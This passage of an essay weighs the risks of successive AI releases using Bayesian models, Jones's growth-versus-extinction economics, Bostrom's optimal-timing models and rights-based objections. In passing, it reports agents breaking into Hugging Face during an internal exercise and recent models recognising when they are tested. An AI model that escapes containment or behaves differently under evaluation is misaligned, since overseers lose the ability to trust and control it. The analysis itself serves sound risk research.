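One possibility is that exactly one of ten steps is fatal, and each is equally likely to be that one. The first step then carries a risk of 1 in 10. After five safe steps, the fatal one must be among the remaining five, so the risk of the next step rises to 1 in 5.

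Another possibility is that every step carries the same risk, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose that to begin with every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, which makes the risk of the first step 1 in 2. Each safe step is then evidence that p is low, because a long run of luck would be surprising if p were high. After n safe steps, the estimate for the next is the average of p, with each value weighted by how likely it made that record:

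∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After five safe steps the risk has fallen to 1 in 7.

| Safe steps so far | Risk of the next if one rung in ten is fatal | Risk of the next if the risk is constant but unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% |
| 9 | 100% | 9% |

Two people can reasonably draw opposite lessons from the same five safe steps. If every step carries the same unknown risk, each success is evidence that the risk is low. If exactly one of ten steps is disastrous, but no one knows which, each success makes the next step more dangerous. Suppose someone starts out thinking these two views equally likely and, under the first, treats every level of risk as equally likely. They would put the risk of the next step at 30% at the start, 19% after five safe steps and 55% after nine. An unbroken run of safe steps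 would therefore lower their estimate at first and later raise it.

A falling risk per step can still add up to a large total. In the second picture, even after five steps have gone well, the chance of disaster in the next five is 5 in 11, or about 45%.

Few people would start from a risk of 1 in 2, and a safe record has much less effect on a low estimate. A similar model starts at 1 in 50, or 2%, and gives 1 in (50 + n) after n safe releases. Five safe releases lower the risk only from 2% to 1.8%. Over the first 35 releases, the cumulative risk is 42%, compared with 51% in Häggström's case. The total is lower because the 2% is now an average over possible worlds, and in some of them AI stays quite safe however many models companies release.

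Assuming a constant risk per step makes sense when the steps resemble one another. A driverless car faces much the same streets this week as last week, so millions of safe miles are good evidence about the next million. But each new AI model is supposed to be more capable than the one before, so the safety record of earlier models may not carry over to later ones. Häggström accepts that no model has yet caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mostly because the models have been too weak to put the companies' safety tests under real strain.

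The fixed-ladder picture also has a weakness. Its risk rises only because it assumes that a fatal rung exists, and nobody has shown that one does, let alone that it is among the next few. Developers would learn more by examining each step than by counting steps. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, provided far more evidence about what agents might do than another uneventful release would have.

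A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back on AI progress will find only steps that people survived. Their survival is still some evidence about the risk, because they probably wouldn't be there if every step had been very dangerous. But airlines became safe by investigating crashes, and nobody could investigate a catastrophe that killed everyone.

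### Pricing a step by what it leads to

Taking one step can make the next more likely, and a full estimate of a step's risk has to include this effect. The calculations so far leave it out, because they consider only whether a developer takes a given step.

Suppose a new model brings a benefit of 1 unit and an expected loss of 0.5 from the harm that the model itself might do. On those figures it is worth releasing. Suppose also that its release adds 5 percentage points to the chance that developers go on to later steps, and that those steps would bring a net expected loss of 50 after counting their benefits. The total is then

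1 − 0.5 − (0.05 × 50) = −2

A model that seemed to gain half a unit turns out to lose four times that much. If developers could reliably stop after this release, the last term would disappear and the total would be +0.5. The break-even point is an added 1% chance that people continue, so even a slight effect on that chance can determine whether the release is worthwhile when the later steps are bad enough.

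The same calculation can favour release. If someone expects the later steps to bring a net gain of 50, the 5% adds 2.5 and the total is +3. Two people who agree about everything the next model will do can therefore still disagree about whether to release it, because they expect different results from the later steps.

The calculation can also include OpenAI's view that releases teach developers how to make the next system safe. Say there was already a 40% chance of going on to the later steps, and the release raises it to 45%. Without the release, the expected loss from those steps is 0.40 × 50 = 20. If lessons from the release reduce the later loss from 50 to 48, the expected loss is 0.45 × 48 = 21.6, which is still worse than not releasing. If they reduce it to 44, the expected loss is 19.8, and the release has made the future slightly safer as well as bringing its own benefit. So a developer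 has to show that the lessons from a release reduce the expected loss by more than the higher chance of continuing increases it.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely. Adding up the risks also requires some care, because 20 releases can't each be fully responsible for the final outcome.

This is a slippery-slope argument, as opponents may point out. Such arguments have a poor reputation because people often use them to reject a harmless step by describing a terrible one, without explaining how the first leads to the second. The calculation shows that a good slippery-slope argument needs a reason to think this step raises the chance of the later ones, and some idea of how much. A successful AI model plausibly does raise that chance, for example by attracting revenue and investment. It is much less clear how much a single release adds, because most of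 the money and enthusiasm would be there without it.

A slippery-slope argument is weaker when it relies on the lack of a clear boundary, because people draw workable lines through gradual changes all the time. Even if there is no important difference between one model and the next, someone who accepts the first doesn't have to accept all the rest. Any line may be arbitrary, but that is a problem mainly when somebody is free to move it. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour saves lives, though nothing special happens to a car at exactly that speed. The self-torturer would also do well to stop at 100, even though no setting on Quinn's device is the point where the pain begins.

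Researchers have sometimes stopped partway, as they did with some flu experiments and with mirror bacteria. These cases count against the claim that nobody can stop once a technology is under way. But they are limited evidence about AI, because only a few research groups had to give anything up, they had no paying customers, and no step in their work paid $250 billion.

### Whether safety measures only raise the height of the fall

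Safety work can itself be a step that leads to others. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this idea to a startling conclusion. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They argue that AI safety measures may do the same:

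1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, such as an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people should not take these safety measures.

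Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone will accept. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, because cleaning a scalpel doesn't produce a more dangerous scalpel later. They discuss three kinds of reply.

Optimists deny that failure is certain and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The paper answers that every safety measure depends on fallible people, such as regulators and programmers, and that causing damage doesn't require the precision that safety does. Hitting a dartboard is fairly easy, but the throw gets much harder each time the target shrinks. AI could help with safety too, but if its power to protect and its power to destroy grow at the same pace, destruction will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens,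 the worse it will be.

Other people hope to soften the fall, as a net would. Cappelen and colleagues reply that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, just as anyone can make a ripple in a pond but hardly anyone could remove one. They concede, however, that handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. She might climb higher with them and still come to less harm.

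A third group, whom the paper calls holists, object to focusing on the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but it would be absurd to let the village die for that reason. The paper answers that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters are coming, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

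The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose that AI without a safety measure is certain to fail and do 10 units of harm, while AI with the measure has only a 60% chance of ever failing but would do 15 units of harm if it did. The measure lowers the expected harm from 10 units to 9, even though a failure would be worse. A measure that only delays the failure doesn't lower the expected harm in this way, although people would still gain the years before it.

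The word "safety" also covers very different things. Nielsen's example, the training that made ChatGPT polite enough to be popular, is like the chalk that helps the climber grip. A test that leads a company to hold a model back is more like a friend who talks the climber into coming down. The argument is a good reason to ask which of these a measure resembles, but not a reason to give up both.

Unlike a climber, who is back on the ground after a fall, AI developers who caused a disaster would still have their chips, research and models, and could resume from where they had stopped. An early disaster would prevent a later and larger one only if it persuaded people to stop or to build differently. Otherwise, those 10,000 people would have died and the larger disaster would still be ahead.

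## Calculations that trade benefits against extinction

A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction the benefits of further AI progress would justify. Their answers range from almost none to 97%, and most of the difference comes from assumptions about what kind of benefit AI brings and whose interests count.

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes them much richer but might kill them all. A journal published the paper in 2024.

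In his simplest model, running the AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate that AI makes possible. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The survivors then enjoy the higher consumption for good. Let u(c) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets each year from consumption c, and count death as zero. The best T is the one that maximises

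e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today. The size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future both drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

One more year of AI brings growth of g and a risk δ of losing everything. It is therefore worth continuing until

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and u′(c) is the well-being that a little extra consumption adds. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

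Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. A year of life is initially worth 6, which is below that ratio, so people should run the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion, or γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

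| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That value reaches 10 when consumption is e^4, or about 55, times today's level. Getting there takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. So people with this utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

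If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and cannot rise above 7 however wealthy people become. People already have six sevenths of the maximum, so they have little reason to risk extinction for the rest.

Even with logarithmic utility, the gamble is less attractive than a 55-fold gain suggests. A 67% chance of a utility of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7, compared with a certain 6 for people who never start.

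At an annual risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not run the AI at all. In general, the first year is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below g/6, or about 1.7% when growth is 10%. Risk aversion doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how long people should keep running the AI once they start.

Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up" and says that a reasonable range for the true risk includes both. This makes the logarithmic case nearly useless as advice, since the right answer could be 40 years of AI or none. His more robust result is that people for whom extra wealth soon loses its value should risk very little for it. He also points out that people will disagree about the gamble for good reasons, since someone very poor has much more to gain from higher consumption than someone already comfortable.

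### Why longer lives change the result

Jones's second model adds medicine. People now face a single risk of extinction at the moment they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half as many deaths |
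|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For cautious people, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth. When γ, which measures risk aversion, is 2, infinite wealth raises utility from 6 to 7. That gain would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven if consumption otherwise stayed flat. But under Jones's discounting of the future, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the limit is one in fourteen.

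Halving the death rate raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and another 1% of people die each year. Each future year therefore counts for 2% less than the one before, and the whole future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of life at a steady level of well-being. If only 0.5% of people die each year, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years reduces their expected value to 50. Faster growth accounts for the remaining 4 percentage points.

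Jones says that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A second car is worth less than the first, but in this model each year of a person's second century is worth as much as a year of the first, so the benefit of longer life has no upper limit.

The assumption about medicine therefore matters more than the one about growth. Jones assumes that AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but trials of medical AI so far have shown nothing close to that. The higher acceptable risk also requires that the longer lives depend on the dangerous AI. If narrow AI and ordinary research could halve the death rate without it, people would get the extra years either way, and with γ at 2 the acceptable risk would fall back to about 4%.

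### How much safety is worth buying

In both models, the choice is between taking the risk and refusing it, but people could also spend money to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much reducing the risk would be worth.

US agencies value an average American's life at $10 million or more when they set safety rules. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, which shows that people will bear large costs to avoid a risk of that size. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount to give up.

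In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output on it would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output, or more than $13,000 per American, every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the rest it was zero or close to it, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good. All these figures ignore future generations. When Jones gives future generations a modest weight, the best level of spending in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

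Nobody knows how much spending on safety reduces the risk, so the exact percentages mean little. The result still shows a gap in the stepwise argument. A developer can be wrong to release a model whose benefits exceed its risk if a few months of affordable work would have made it much safer.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arrives at far higher figures than Jones does for cautious people. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player risks a life that was otherwise in no danger. He thinks people are more like a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

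Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He contrasts it with the impersonal view, which also counts the value of future lives whose existence depends on our choice.

His first model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person another 40 years. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

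(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends on how much life the launch would add. If superintelligence extended people's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Even that is strange, because it means accepting a one-in-three chance of dying today to make one's remaining life 50% longer.

Bostrom and Jones differ so much mainly because they assume people would gain different things from AI. In Jones's first model, people gain consumption, and each further increase soon adds little value. Bostrom assumes they gain years of life, and he begins by valuing the thousandth year as much as the coming one.

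If people instead discount each future year by 3%, a rate Bostrom uses, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years at today's value and the 40 years about 18. The threshold then drops from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 72%.

### How long to wait

Few people think the only choice is to launch today or never, so Bostrom's next model has safety improve with time. In it, the risk of a catastrophic launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year, while one person in 40 dies each year.

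Delaying the launch by a year makes it less likely to kill everyone still alive, but 2.5% of people die during that year and lose their chance of a much longer life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. The deaths offset only about 1.2 points of that gain, because those people had just a 50% chance of surviving the launch, so waiting is better. Each further year lowers the risk by less, and eventually the loss from the deaths exceeds the gain from waiting.

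Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the rate at which the risk declines, m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after it (1/1,400). The table gives some of his results.

| Initial risk and yearly reduction | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once |
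| 50%, falling by 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Discounting favours waiting here, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that people would be risking their lives to gain. The prospect of a better life after the launch favours hurrying, because every year of delay postpones that life. If that life were good enough, discounting would also become a reason to hurry, since impatient people would want it sooner. Bostrom finds that improving an already very good later life has little further effect, because the decision then depends on people's chance of living to see it.

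The longest delays come when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait provides most of the safety people could get, while if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

The launch would still be dangerous after these short delays. Without discounting, if the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 19%. Bostrom gets similar results when he assumes, based on health research, that people are mildly risk-averse about length of life. With a starting risk of 50%, they would then launch after 8.4 years, at a risk of 20.6%.

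### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more detailed model drops the unrealistic assumption that safety progress is steady. He expects researchers to make only moderate progress before a superintelligence exists, because they can't study it yet. Once they have it, they could test it directly and use it to help with the safety work. Progress would be very fast for a few months, then slow down as they solved the easier problems.

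In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away, and until then safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year. Once the system is ready, safety work reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, before progress slows again. Bostrom finds that developers should pause at that point for about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and for 1.3 years if it is 50%. If they could also speed up the first phase, in both cases they should skip all five years of it and then pause for 1.3 years, because waiting reduces the risk much less before the system is ready than it does afterwards.

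He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then hold back before full deployment. Amodei uses similar reasoning when he says that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to learn from.

The advice to hurry depends on an assumed burst of safety progress, which requires a system that researchers can study without being misled and can contain while they do so. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging on both points. Anthropic's recent models often recognise tests, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal exercise. A dangerous AI may not be safe even while its deployment is delayed.

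Bostrom also models safety tests that could reveal how risky the system is. Developers should then launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, instead of fixing a launch date. He adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### What people want

Bostrom estimates what would be good for people, which may differ from what they want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to this and to much else in the paper. He imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects the person to dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%.

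A defender could say that these people would want the gamble if they thought about it properly. Häggström calls that paternalism, and a particularly bad kind when the gamble carries a 95% chance that everyone dies. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

Häggström has no survey to support his guess, and people's first reactions to bizarre choices are a poor guide to what they would decide after reflection. But Bostrom's own example suggests that people are very cautious about their lives. He says few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. His allowance for risk aversion is large enough to rule out that bet, yet it lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%. Someone who would refuse even a 5% risk of death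 for 1,400 years of life must value the later centuries far less than Bostrom assumes.

Bostrom considers one view of this kind, on which a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. It would favour much longer delays, because the young would risk losing a full life while the old had little left to gain. He rejects it, arguing that people undervalue extra years mainly because they associate old age with illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not of how much danger a 30-year-old would accept for a chance to live until the year 3000.

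The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. He thinks society should hurry more if it gives extra weight to the worst off. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Bostrom allows that an old person might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake. He expects this to roughly balance out, because young people also have parents and grandparents they want to save.

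### Whether it is now or never

In terms of the surgery comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to "now or never" is that the patient has other treatments. Besides ordinary medicine and narrow AI, they suggest preserving the brains of people who die too soon, so that later medicine might revive them.

Bostrom's paper partly allows for such alternatives. He finds that it would make sense to wait longer if people were dying much less often before the launch. If the initial risk were 50% and fell by 10% a year, and other medical progress raised average remaining life from 40 years to 100, his formula would give a delay of about 17 years instead of 9. People would then launch at a risk of 8% instead of 19%. This effect is hard to see in his simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, because the risk threshold there would still be 93%.

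Bostrom agreed with readers that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He doubts either will come soon enough to help most people. Longevity research has been slow, and hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation, though he thinks there is a fair chance the technology already works. His doubts are reasonable, but the medical benefits of superintelligence are also a forecast. A fair comparison would assign probabilities to medical progress with and without superintelligence, whereas Bostrom treats progress without it as a variation on his main case.

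### Killing 97% of people to benefit 3%

Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. One reader used this to recast the 97% threshold as a plan to give 3% of people another 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would be the same as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anybody would call the plan monstrous, but the launch is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas the 3% could have children and rebuild.

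Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models add considerations that this one leaves out. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing a random group of people and letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave the survivors and the victims with extremely unequal lives, which bothers people who care about equality of outcomes.

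These replies explain why the massacre seems worse, but they don't answer the reader's main point, which is that the model gives no value to somebody being left. Jones acknowledges that his own model has the same feature. It treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He says that many people would reject this equivalence, and that rejecting it could lower the risk they should accept.

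Bostrom's results change a lot if people care even a little about the future. If the risk of ending human history starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in his basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%, half as high.

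Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He finds this especially odd from a philosopher whose earlier work did so much to make people care about them. Bostrom says he has set the impersonal view aside for later, but Häggström thinks this lets him argue for haste and disown the conclusion when challenged. Bostrom told another critic that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. Bostrom also writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

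Exploring a moral view without endorsing it is normal in philosophy. But the surgery comparison is easier to remember than the qualification. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper without its caveats.

### The impersonal view

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers what is lost by delaying technology, from the impersonal view. It argues that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make an existential catastrophe less likely, because a delay uses up only a small part of the future, while extinction destroys all of it.

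For example, suppose humanity could flourish for another million years. Waiting a century for superintelligence would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The person-affecting view gives such a different answer because billions of people who might otherwise have lived much longer would die during that century.

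The impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. If nuclear war or engineered diseases carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a century of waiting would bring a risk of almost 10%. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs such background dangers against the risk of the launch. Bostrom summarises the result as a rule to wait while safety is improving faster, in proportion, than the background risk accumulates. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk, so making AI safer may only encourage them to launch it earlier.

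Jones found a different exception. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. Births continue at the same rate in his model, so the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the gain from adopting AI becomes enormous.

That result depends on the assumption that society must adopt AI now or never, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject. In Jones's model, a society that refuses AI keeps the higher death rate forever. If it could wait 50 years and adopt a safer version, it would lose 50 years of the benefit but keep almost all of the rest. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore want to wait, if waiting makes AI safer and isn't too dangerous in itself.

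Taken literally, the impersonal view also has strange consequences. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point had at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. Häggström, who cares a great deal about future generations, wrote a few years later that he was extremely uneasy about politicians using this claim to guide policy.

Most people probably fall somewhere between the two views. Bostrom argued in reply to a critic that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on possible people in the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction, and that governments do plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Both are right about how governments behave. A person can care mostly about people alive today and still want to wait much longer than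 is optimal in Bostrom's models, as the calculation with a tenth of life expectancy shows.

### A dial, a launch and a single step

A company deciding whether to release its next model can't use any of these figures directly. Jones assumes that people can keep advancing AI for as long as they like, with the same risk each year. Bostrom models superintelligence as a single launch. He accepts that it may arrive through many small advances and deployments, but expects the same considerations to apply.

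These calculations also apply to small steps, but the acceptable risk is much smaller. For a small step, Jones's condition limits the risk of extinction to a sixth of the lasting rise in consumption. A model that permanently made everyone 1% richer would justify a risk of about 1 in 600. If an equally good model would have arrived six months later anyway, the gain is only six months of the extra 1%, or about $200 for an average American. If a life is valued at $10 million, $200 compensates for a risk of 1 in 50,000.

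A calculation based on lives saved gives a similar answer. Suppose the release brought forward, by six months, a medical advance that prevents 1% of the world's deaths. It would save about 310,000 people, or 1 in 26,000 people alive. On the person-affecting view, that would justify roughly a 1 in 26,000 chance of killing everyone, or a somewhat smaller chance if most of the people saved were old. The 2% risk in Häggström's example is hundreds of times higher than these benefits would justify.

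A supporter of rapid progress could reply that the main benefit of a release is that it brings superintelligence closer. If a release brought a safe superintelligence forward by one month, about 5 million people who would have died might live for centuries. That is about 0.06% of the world's population, which could justify a much larger risk than the other benefits do. But the earlier arrival would also leave one month less for safety work. If the risk of the launch were 50% and falling by 10% a year, losing that month would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk, several times the 0.06% gained. If the risk were 1%, losing the month would add almost nothing. The release could therefore be a mistake or a great benefit, depending on how dangerous the launch would be.

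All these models also assume that somebody can control the course or timing of AI development. Bostrom says nobody has that much control. In Jones's model, people with a risk aversion of 2 do best if they run AI for 4.5 years and then stop. If they continue, the accumulated risk outweighs the extra wealth, and after about ten years they are worse off than if they had never started. Someone who accepts Jones's figures but doubts that people would stop within ten years should therefore oppose starting, even though the first year, taken alone, is worth the risk.

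## Whether anyone may impose the risk on others

Even if figures like these show that a release is worth its risk, a company may have no right to take that risk with other people's lives. The taxi driver in Häggström's example at least asks his passengers before he tries to jump the drawbridge. Häggström points out that Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the people whose lives a new model might endanger.

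| | Taxi | Release of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Four | About eight billion |
| Benefit | Five minutes saved | Possibly very large, but unevenly shared |
| Chance of disaster | 1% | No reliable estimate |
| Permission | The driver asks | The developer asks hardly anyone |
| Effect of a refusal | The car waits | None |

Häggström counts all these differences against Altman, but the odds and the stakes are less clear-cut than he suggests. The unknown odds could turn out to be far below 1%, and the stakes include benefits much greater than five minutes. The missing permission would matter even if the odds were good, because a driver who jumped after his passengers refused would wrong them even if the car landed safely.

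### Rights and totals

Most people think nobody has a right to kill them. It is harder to say whether they also have a right against anyone raising their risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that a strict right of this kind would forbid anyone to drive in a town where other people live. Häggström doesn't support a strict right either. He would let a taxi driver try a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of a fatal crash, since crossing a street is far more dangerous than that.

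The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could set a probability of harm below which the right no longer applies. Rights theories traditionally hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they provide no threshold below which a harm is too small to count, and a minimum probability seems equally arbitrary.

The alternative is to add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the best total. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues against this in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, using the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one person can repair. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager lets the gas out instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman gives the better total, with 0.9 expected deaths rather than 10. Hansson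 thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him in, because doing so would be unfair to him.

Comparing total benefits with total harms also leaves out who gains. In another of Hansson's examples, a polluting factory brings Sweden economic benefits that outweigh the harm to health, but the people who live next to it bear all the harm and get only a small share of those benefits. A standard risk-benefit analysis would approve the factory without considering this.

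The usual defence of judging risks by expected totals is that it works out well in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson points out that this reasoning fails for events as extreme as nuclear war. It also fails for extinction, because good luck later can't make up for it.

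### A fair system of risks

Hansson himself proposes that everyone has a right not to face risks that other people create, except when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition. Ann's driving puts Ben at risk, but Ben may drive too, and both gain from living in a town with cars. Even if Ben never drives, he gets other benefits in exchange, such as ambulances and deliveries.

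The condition applies to each exposed person, so a company can't satisfy it by showing that humanity gains on average. The risk is unusually equal, because an uncontrollable system would kill the company's shareholders along with everyone else. But the benefits are shared much less equally, since a shareholder might become rich while a translator loses her living. The translator also can't put Altman at a comparable risk in return, as one driver can with another. For the arrangement to be fair to her, she would have to get something else, such as cheap medical care, a share of the profits or some say in the rules.

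It also matters what the company compares the risk with. Someone may be better off with advanced AI than with none, but worse off than if the same AI had arrived two years later at half the risk. Hansson's criterion, as stated, doesn't specify which comparison counts, but the taxi case suggests that it is the one with later, safer AI. The passengers benefit from the ride, but that doesn't justify the jump, because the driver could wait five minutes and still take them home. Likewise, an AI company has to justify the risk it could have avoided, and the general benefits of AI are not enough for that. The hard cases are people who can't wait, such as a patient who will die within a year.

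A defender of AI companies could describe innovation as the fair system. In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson recalls people asking who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models, and replies that one could equally ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or cars. Those inventions caused huge upheavals without general consent, and most people alive today are better off for them. But that system worked because societies survived its mistakes and could respond to them, for example by requiring seat belts. A step in AI that might end the whole system is harder to justify as part of it.

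### The driving objection

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker says that anyone who objects to AI because it endangers others is probably a hypocrite. He points out that people who drive to work may run someone over, and people who play outside may catch a disease that goes on to cause human extinction, so "risking the death of others cannot itself be the end of the argument". He adds that anyone who argues about which numbers are acceptable has conceded that only consequences matter.

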